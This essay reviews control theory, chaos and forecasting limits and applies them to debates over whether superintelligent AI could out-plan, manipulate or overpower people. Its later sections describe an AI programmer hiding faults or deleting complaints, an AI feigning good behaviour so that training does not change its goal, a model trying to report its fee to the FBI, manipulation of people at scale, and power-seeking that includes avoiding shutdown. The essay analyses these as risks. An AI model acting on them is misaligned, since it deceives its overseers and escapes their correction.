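The general result for systems with several variables is the data-rate theorem. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable growth factors:

$$R > \sum_{|a_i| > 1} \log_2 |a_i| \quad \text{bits per step.}$$

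A controller needs more than $2 + 1 = 3$ bits per step to stabilize a system whose errors grow by factors of 4 and 2 in two directions and halve in a third. The third direction requires no information because errors there die out without control. In nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones, the formula applies near the point where the controller is meant to hold the system. Bringing the system back from far away is a different and often harder problem.

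The theorem also helps explain why control can be much easier than prediction. To forecast the doubling quantity 20 steps ahead to within a millimetre, an observer has to know its present value to within a millionth of a millimetre, which takes 20 more bits of precision than an ordinary ruler provides. Even then, the observer can't predict later disturbances from the initial measurement. The feedback controller gathers a similar amount of information, but at a little over one bit per step, when each error is already large enough to see.

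### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a related limit that applies to any physical system. They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they proved that the entropy a feedback controller can remove is at most

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I.$$

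Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most uncertainty any open-loop action could remove, and $I$ is the information the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller achieves nothing, since a flipped switch is still equally likely to be in either position. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can always leave the switch at 0. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits and the switch ends at 0 nine times in ten, which reduces the uncertainty about the switch's position by the same 0.53 bits.

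In the doubling example, each step adds one bit of uncertainty, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is −1 and the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop uncertainty from growing. This agrees with the data-rate theorem. But Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that low uncertainty is only a precondition for control, because a controller could hold a system precisely in the wrong place. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves for future work the study of controllers that remember, learn and adapt.

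The bound also allows for control without any information. If the controller could force the switch to 0 from either position, it would remove the whole bit without looking. Kapitza's pendulum, which the physicist Pyotr Kapitza analysed in 1951, is a striking case. A rigid rod balanced upright on a pivot normally falls over, but it stays up if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough. The shaking makes the rod's tilt oscillate slightly. The tilt is a little larger while the pivot accelerates downwards, which swings the rod back towards upright, than while it accelerates upwards, which pushes the rod away. On average the rod returns to the vertical. For a rod of length $L$ with its weight at the top, shaken over a distance $A$ either side of the middle at angular frequency $\omega$, the condition is

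$$A^2\omega^2 > 2gL,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm rod shaken 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes per second. The motor has no sensor and makes no predictions, although whoever designed it had to understand the physics.

### Controlling chaos

The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict also lets a controller redirect them with very little force. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do this without knowing the system's equations. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating patterns that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. It passes close to each of them from time to time and then drifts away. Their method works as follows:

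1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of its short periodic orbits in the data.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance, such as the highest output from a chemical reactor.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves this orbit, in which direction, and how the orbit shifts when an adjustable setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
5. Adjust the setting so that the next pass lands on a path that leads back to the orbit, and repeat whenever the system starts to drift.

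The adjustments are small in the logistic map, a simple chaotic model to which Touchette and Lloyd applied the method. The map $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$ has an unstable resting point at $x = 0.75$ when $r = 4$. A small deviation from this point doubles at each step and moves to the other side of the point. The controller can cancel a deviation $d$ by raising $r$ by about $10.7d$ for one step. If $x$ is 0.76, the controller raises $r$ from 4 to 4.107. The deviation falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, and after one more correction it is below 0.00001.

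A controller that can change $r$ by no more than this must wait until $x$ comes within 0.01 of the resting point, which takes more than a hundred steps on average. With adjustments a tenth as large, the wait is about ten times longer. Ott and colleagues derived a similar law for systems with more variables and confirmed it in simulations. They also found that an occasional large disturbance could knock the system away from its orbit. It then behaved chaotically until it happened to return and the controller stabilized it again.

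Chaos can be an advantage for control because small adjustments can move a chaotic system into any of many different orbits, whereas they only slightly change the behaviour of a system that already repeats itself. *Controlling Chaos*, a review by Ott (2006), lists experiments that used this method on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue.

He also describes how NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet in 1985 with the little fuel it had left, by exploiting its chaotic motion in the gravity of the Earth and Moon. This success was different because the engineers had to calculate a long, complicated path in advance. They could do so because spacecraft move through nearly empty space, which physicists can model very accurately.

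Some systems, including certain lasers, change as fast as a controller can measure and respond. To deal with this, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead, which requires a small amount of prediction.

### Learned control of fusion plasma

Fusion experiments depend on this kind of fast correction. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable, so any movement up or down grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to prevent this. In a simulation based on earlier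 experiments, the network received the plasma's height as input, set the voltage on a control coil, and got a reward whenever the error in height shrank. The simulation treated the plasma as a rigid body and ignored its internal turbulence.

The network then controlled the real machine for short periods in more than ten discharges (individual runs of the plasma) and kept the plasma stable each time. The researchers examined seven discharges closely, comparing 100 milliseconds under the machine's usual controller with the next 100 under the network. Average errors were typically between 1 and 5 mm for both, and the network used less voltage every time. The network was therefore about as accurate as the conventional controller, and neither makes long-range forecasts.

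Its accuracy fell in one discharge when operators began to reduce the plasma current, because the plasma no longer behaved like the one in training. Feedback can also fail often. Of the machine's 251 discharges before this experiment, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical instability caused 77% of those disruptions.

Prediction still helps when the available actions are slow. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes a system for running AI controllers on an American tokamak. One controller continually estimates the probability of a tearing mode, an instability in the magnetic field. It redirects one microwave beam when the probability passes 10% and a second at 20%, because the mirrors that aim the beams take time to turn. The whole system was designed to update every 5 to 50 milliseconds, and Rothstein and colleagues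 consider it unsuitable for vertical instabilities, which can develop in under a millisecond.

### The dispute over pinball

Heninger calculated that an atom-sized error spoils any forecast of a pinball's path after 12 bounces. He argues in an article for AI Impacts that this limits skill as well as prediction, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball better after 8 bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit. Heninger explains that good players succeed by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it safely, so that it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table.

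The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this explanation refutes the conclusion. Experts score very highly because they avoid positions that require a long forecast, so a prediction limit of 12 bounces, or 1,200, does not show how well anyone can play. He argued that fast reactions, accurate predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another, and gave the control of fusion plasma as an example. He added that an agent that really wanted a high score could move the ball with a magnet, reprogram the machine or pay an expert to play, instead of playing the game as intended.

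Gwern is right about pinball as people play it. Heninger's calculation concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch, so the launch is an open-loop action, and no amount of intelligence would raise the limit in that game. But if a player could measure the ball and nudge it after every bounce, the player would need only about 2.3 bits of information per bounce to offset the fivefold growth in error, and the ball could stay between the disks indefinitely.

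Gwern also argues, less convincingly, that if a butterfly can cause a hurricane, there must be a place where flapping wings could stop one. Even if such a place exists, finding it would require a forecast accurate enough to trace the effect of a single butterfly, and chaos rules that out. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method avoids this problem because it acts only when the system is already close to the desired orbit, and the result of each nudge is visible one step later. Someone trying to stop a hurricane with tiny nudges weeks in advance would get no such feedback.

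Avoiding chaos can also prevent an agent from reaching its goals. Pinball designers put high-scoring ramps where a skilled player can reach them reliably, but an agent's goals may not be as easy to reach reliably. If the only way to reach a goal is through the unpredictable region, the agent has to accept the risk, give up the goal or find a way to change the system.

### When long-range forecasts matter

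In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) modelled an agent in a changing environment. The agent does better the more closely its activities match current conditions, but adjusting those activities lowers its payoff. They calculated the value of accurate forecasts at each distance into the future and found that short-range accuracy was often more important than long-range accuracy, even when adjusting lowered the payoff sharply, the distant future was very uncertain and the agent cared a great deal about it.

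A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agent pays the square of its mismatch with the environment in each period, plus $\alpha$ times the square of any change it makes. Ignoring discounting, its best policy gives a forecast for $k$ periods ahead a weight proportional to $\mu^k$, where

$$\mu = \frac{1 + 2\alpha - \sqrt{1 + 4\alpha}}{2\alpha}.$$

| Cost of adjustment ($\alpha$) | $\mu$ | Weight of a forecast 10 periods ahead, relative to present conditions |
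|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 37% |

An agent that can adjust easily has almost no use for a long-range forecast, since it can wait and respond to what happens. When adjustment is very difficult, the agent has to start preparing early, so the forecast becomes valuable. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association contrasts planners who can revise their decisions with farmers who choose a crop at the start of the season. If the rains fail two months later, the farmers can't switch crops, so they need a good seasonal forecast.

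### Where feedback fails

Feedback works only if the controller can measure the system and act on it before the error becomes too large to correct. Suppose the controller in the doubling example can correct by at most 100 mm per step. If it stops working for five steps, the error can reach 63 mm, which the controller can still correct once it restarts. After six steps the error can be 127 mm, which doubles to 254 mm at the next step. The maximum correction reduces that to about 154 mm, so the error keeps growing even though the controller is working again. Better predictions would not help at that point, though they might have helped the controller prepare for the interruption.

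Some actions allow no correction. Someone who releases a virus or launches an unguided missile gets one attempt and has to rely on what they could predict or test beforehand. Slow results cause a similar difficulty. If a policy takes 50 years to show its effects, a government might see the outcome of only one or two attempts in a century. It can measure progress along the way only if it knows which early signs are related to the final result. An agent that pursues a distant goal through feedback therefore needs intermediate steps it can check, or a position from which it can keep correcting its course throughout.

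Opponents create a further problem because they can respond to the controller. The controller's guarantee still holds against an opponent who can push the doubling quantity by at most 1 mm per step, since it covers the worst possible sequence of such pushes. But a real opponent may be able to push harder, falsify the measurements, cut off the controller's access or wait until the controller is slowest to react. The controller can improve its defences in turn, so the result depends on the two sides' relative speed, resources and access, and on how much long-term strategy rewards intelligence.

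## How much better foresight helps in human affairs

Some stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, depend on very long plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a typical story, in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its keeper speak to the next person in a slightly different tone. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous, because at some point the chain will depend on something chaotic, and adds that few people worry about AI because of it. A more serious worry is that an AI could plan better than people over several years, much as a chess program plans better than a grandmaster over a few dozen moves.

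### The case for diminishing returns

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that this advantage would be small. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. But its opponents would have AI tools too, so Barak and Edelman think the relevant comparison is between a long-term AI and people who use AI for short-term work.

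A goal is short-term in their sense if someone can judge the result on its own merits. An engineer can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, but nobody can be sure that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it.

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that skill matters more as a forecaster looks further ahead and the task gets harder, but only up to a point. Past that point, the future is so uncertain that even the best possible forecast is hardly better than a simple rule of thumb. A supercomputer, for example, greatly improves a forecast of next Tuesday's weather but is no help in forecasting a Tuesday next year. They think business and politics work the same way, because both involve large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If they are right, an AI engineer would be a big improvement on a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would be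 a much smaller improvement on a human one.

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The board would have to trust it for years. They see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

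Long tasks are also harder to train for. Suppose an AI gets a reward only when it completes a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from. Developers can reward progress along the way, but for a ten-year strategy they may not know which early results count as progress.

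### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their case with scores from intelligence tests that Swedish men took for military service. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
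| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population. But about one man in five scores higher on cognitive tests than the average head of a large firm. They also doubt that companies paying high salaries would overlook cleverer candidates who could do the job better.

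These figures are good evidence that employers and voters don't choose leaders mainly for intelligence, but much weaker evidence that more intelligence wouldn't help. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off with some other useful trait, such as charisma, would produce the same pattern. Suppose, for example, that a job goes to the best one man in a thousand, and performance depends partly on intelligence and partly on unrelated traits. If the correlation between intelligence and performance is 0.25, the men who get the job will average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. Yet in this model, each extra unit of intelligence improves performance by the same amount at every level.

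There is direct evidence of selection for other traits. In a 2018 study using the same Swedish tests, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that heads of large companies scored about half a standard deviation higher than doctors on non-cognitive ability, which psychologists assessed in interviews. The route into each job also matters, since Swedish medical schools select mainly on grades and test scores. Chief executives' average intelligence score also rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, which is hard to explain if intelligence adds little to long-term decisions.

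### Headroom above human ability

The gap between human skill at a task and the best possible skill is sometimes called headroom. AI Impacts illustrates it with three games. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has a lot, and programs have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, chaos prevents any player from planning far ahead.

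AI Impacts agrees with Barak and Edelman that chaos lowers the ceiling on some skills, but disagrees that reaching the ceiling necessarily takes less skill in a chaotic domain, because working out the best rules of thumb may be very difficult. Chaos instead reduces the marginal benefit of additional intelligence. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools may be smaller than expected, but that the argument doesn't show it is close to zero.

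Even a small advantage can be decisive if an agent can use it often enough. Suppose an AI wins 52% of even bets against a human opponent. After 1,000 independent bets of equal size, it has an 89% chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to be ahead. Trading shares is similar, because a trader makes many decisions and the errors mostly cancel. But this reasoning doesn't carry over to a 20-year national strategy, where one early mistake can affect everything that follows and nobody can try again.

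A broader objection is that the argument from chaos would also rule out good planning by people. The argument is that good plans require prediction and that chaotic systems, which are common, are unpredictable, so a superintelligence can't plan well. The same reasoning applies to people, yet they landed on the Moon by finding parts of the world regular enough to plan around. To conclude that an AI could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to reconcile with expecting human science to keep progressing.

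The objection works against anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence harmless, but Barak and Edelman make a weaker claim. To refute it, a critic would need evidence that the undiscovered regularities are useful for long-term strategy in particular. Economic growth is one reason to think some are. Weather keeps returning to the same range of states, so its history is a good guide to its distant future. Wealth and technology, however, have grown for centuries without settling into a fixed range. An agent that found a way to make its resources grow slightly faster would benefit for a long time without forecasting any particular event.

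### Long-term aims from short-term tasks

Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI trained on short tasks would develop long-term goals. Their example is a language model that learns to predict the next word and then writes a long text by itself. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would be very improbable, but after about ten, each further "blah" would be easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score would write this way despite the low scores at the start. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each word separately.

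Critics have described two ways short-term training could still produce long-term aims. In one, developers judge an AI programmer by results, such as how few complaints a program attracts in its first week. The AI may learn to hide faults or delete complaints. When the developers discover this months later, they add the case to the training data as something to avoid. That discourages tampering, but it also favours an AI that plans further ahead and hides its tampering so well that nobody finds it. Each correction lengthens the period over which the AI has to keep its tampering hidden.

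The other argument begins with an AI that picks up a long-term goal by accident. If the AI understands that training will change its goal if it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well. Its developers then see the same good behaviour they would see from an AI that only wanted to complete its tasks.

Edelman replied that the position he shares with Barak fails only if this happens to almost every powerful system, and that a business whose AI deceives it has strong reasons to fix the problem. That is a fair answer if the business is the one harmed, but it is less reassuring if the harm falls on others or if the quickest fix is to train away the visible symptoms. Neither mechanism makes an AI better at long-range planning. But an AI with a long-term aim and ordinary foresight could still pursue that aim through the short-term skills Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at, such as breaking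 into computers.

### Chaos in the brain

To manipulate someone, an AI might try to copy the person's brain into a computer, test thousands of remarks on the copy, and use the one that worked best. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that parts of the brain are chaotic, in which case the copy would soon behave differently from the original.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the senses. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, nerve cells in the retina respond the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats every two flashes, and above 12 it repeats every four. Above 15 the response becomes chaotic, and people say that the light flickers. In rabbits, the cells that process smells fire chaotically until the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, and then settle into a repeating pattern specific to that smell.

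Researchers have also measured how fast prediction errors grow in neural activity. Errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the human brain during an epileptic seizure. At the seizure rate, a simulation that started with an error of one part in a million would be useless after 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds. Measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would keep the simulation useful for another 3 to 5 seconds.

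But a seizure is an unusual state, and researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise. It is also unclear whether the chaos at each scale affects the next. If the random motion of molecules averages out at the level of whole neurons, a simulation could ignore it. AI Impacts thinks chaos probably carries through every scale from atoms to behaviour in at least some parts of the brain, some of the time, but nobody has demonstrated this.

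If there is such a chain, no simulation could reproduce a particular person's future behavior in every detail, and completely controlling a brain would require atomic-scale corrections more than once a second. A simulation that diverged from the original might still behave like a plausible version of the same person, just as a climate model produces realistic weather for dates it can't forecast. AI Impacts is unsure of this, because the statistics of a chaotic brain might also change unpredictably.

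### Influence without simulation

Most influence doesn't require predicting exactly what any particular person will do. Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million people, and a better wording raises the response rate from 2% to 2.2%. The campaign will get 2,000 more responses, give or take a few hundred, without knowing who the extra responders will be.

AI systems already influence people this way, with little information about their brains. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it briefly with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion much less than training the model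 to persuade or having it fill its messages with factual claims.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone, where an advantage in intelligence can achieve little. The example fits a single attempt on a determined target, but a manipulator can often choose among many targets, and can watch how a person reacts to each remark and adjust the next one, which is a form of feedback control. AI Impacts proposes checking how much the most skilled human manipulators have achieved, as a rough guide to the most that manipulation can achieve, but had not done so. Chaos makes the AI in the box much less plausible, because that scenario requires one remark to have an exact effect on a series of strangers, but it offers little protection against an AI that talks to millions of people, or to one person every day.

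### How predictable social outcomes are

An experiment published in 2006 measured how much of success is unpredictable even in principle. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what others had chosen. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, so differences between them came from chance and imitation. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost anything could happen to the others. One song that ranked 26th when people chose alone came first in one world and 40th in another.

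No forecaster, however intelligent, could have predicted those results from the songs alone, but influencing them was easier. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed new participants the popularity ranking upside down. Many songs kept the popularity or unpopularity that the false ranking had given them, though the best songs gradually recovered.

Individual lives are hard to predict too. In 2020, Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how each of 4,242 American families was doing when the child was 15. The teams used nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in four other outcomes, including eviction and job loss. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.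 This is strong evidence that better statistical methods could not have predicted much more from those data, but it doesn't show what someone could predict from richer data, such as years of messages and bank records.

The limit on how well people can predict can also rise. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 paper, notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed the theory and instruments to do better. It also cites the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The project's best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The other participants were therefore well short of the limit at 100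 days, although they may have thought that answering the questions correctly was mostly luck.

The record is worse over longer periods. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. They pointed out that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have been female. Nobody in 1880 could therefore have foreseen the events of the twentieth century. But this doesn't rule out skill at predicting what follows once a dictator is in power, and Tetlock's experts might have failed partly because they had received so little feedback.

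### AI forecasters against human experts

AI has improved quickly at the kind of forecasting that tournaments test. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score in each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

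| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

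ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically tied with superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

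Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Many of the questions also came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, reliably beat those prices.

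The evidence that AI matches expert forecasters on short-term questions is now good, but these questions don't test strategy over years. According to Metaculus, the 297 questions in the spring tournament covered events that would be settled between January and May. Nobody can score a five-year forecast by a 2026 model until 2031. Prediction platforms do cover some longer periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, with horizons from hours to years. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but a forecaster can get this result by always giving the historical frequency, so a good match doesn't show much foresight.

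Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, because a planner has to know what would happen after each action it might take. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI was significantly worse at these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to get better at them gradually, and thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

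Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose someone asks whether the economy will be weak in 2027 if the opposition wins an election in 2026. A weak economy helps the opposition win, so the answer may be yes even if the opposition's policies do no harm. To choose well, a planner needs to separate the effects of its action from what merely tends to accompany it. An AI could try to do this by making a forecast for each combination of the relevant background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. No study has shown how well this works. Researchers at the institute plan to test it in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

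Both AI and human forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then did it. This matters because an AI's long-term strategy would depend heavily on how fast AI develops.

### Running a business and finishing long tasks

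Simulated businesses test whether an AI can keep to a plan. In early 2025 the company Andon Labs gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and had them order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But even the best models failed in some runs. Some models misread a delivery date and never recovered, and one tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In a harder version later that year, the leading models turned $500 into roughly $5,000 over a simulated year, and newer models have since earned more. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would have made about $63,000.

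This is evidence of room for improvement, since the models fell far short of what was possible even in a simple market. They fell short because of ordinary mistakes, such as paying suppliers too much, and better models should make fewer of them. The test is weaker evidence about foresight over years, because the shopkeeper sees its sales every day and can correct its prices.

AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that the best agents could complete software tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the best agents often finished tasks that take a person a day or more. If the length doubled every seven months, it would take about six more years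 to grow from one day to five years of full-time work, but it has doubled faster than that since 2024.

These figures measure the amount of work, though, not how far ahead the agent has to see. A program that takes a year to write consists of thousands of small steps, and the agent can test most of them within minutes. Choosing which market to enter may take an afternoon, with results that appear ten years later.

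*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Long-term strategy is also open-ended, so this result bears on it more directly than the software tasks do. This is only a first result, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

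They also give a reason for slow change that is unrelated to prediction. AI may design new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, and they expect the pace of change in general to depend on how fast people and organizations adapt. A hostile AI would face many of the same delays if its plan needed factories, permits or public support. Unlike the limits chaos puts on prediction, these delays can be reduced. Kapoor and colleagues want to shorten some of them, for example by making drug testing more efficient, and an AI could look for plans that avoid them.

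### People with the same tools

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on people being able to use AI without losing to it. Developments in forecasting partly support this. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems, so a government or company could buy forecasts nearly as good as the best available. An AI whose only advantage was better forecasts would not keep it for long.

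Chess is a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. In business and politics, unlike chess, people have to supply the goals and may know things that no database contains. But they also have to turn those goals into tasks that a short-term AI can carry out, and an instruction such as "stop anyone from hacking us" is hard to define precisely.

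Speed also matters, because if people have to approve each decision, their side can respond only as fast as they can read. This delay matters little in a strategy that unfolds over years, where Barak and Edelman's case is strongest. In a cyberattack that lasts minutes, the defenders would have to let their AI act without their approval.

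## Power-seeking when outcomes cannot be foreseen

Whether an AI would want to enter a contest for power is a separate question from whether it could win one. The main reason to expect that it would is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Nick Bostrom put into its usual form in 2012. Bostrom claims that certain things would help agents with very different goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that only wants to calculate digits of π, which would still have a reason to acquire more hardware and to remove anyone who might threaten it.

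This thesis does not require perfect foresight. A student who does not know what career she will choose can still see that savings and good health will help. But the best-known proofs assume that agents plan perfectly, so it matters how much the result depends on that assumption.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of the thesis mathematically. In their model, an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. Its actions can have random results, but it knows the probability of each result. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed, varied the rewards, and asked how often each action was optimal.

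A stripped-down version of their example starts at a fork. If the agent goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor that leads to two rooms, A and B, and it can stay in either. Suppose it cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the time it spends in the corridor makes no difference. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three final states:

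| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. If an assignment favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for Room A or Room B produces one that favours going right. The two swaps give different assignments, so at least twice as many assignments favour going right as favour shutdown. With 99 rooms and no equal rewards, only one assignment in a hundred would favour shutdown.

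The general theorem applies when the final states available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, while moving in other directions leaves thousands of ways to continue. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

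This result depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor, and is equally likely to prefer either. Short planning horizons suit an agent with an inaccurate model, and they also weaken its motive to avoid being turned off, unless it has learned to value the corridor for where it leads.

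Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from state $s$ under reward function $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

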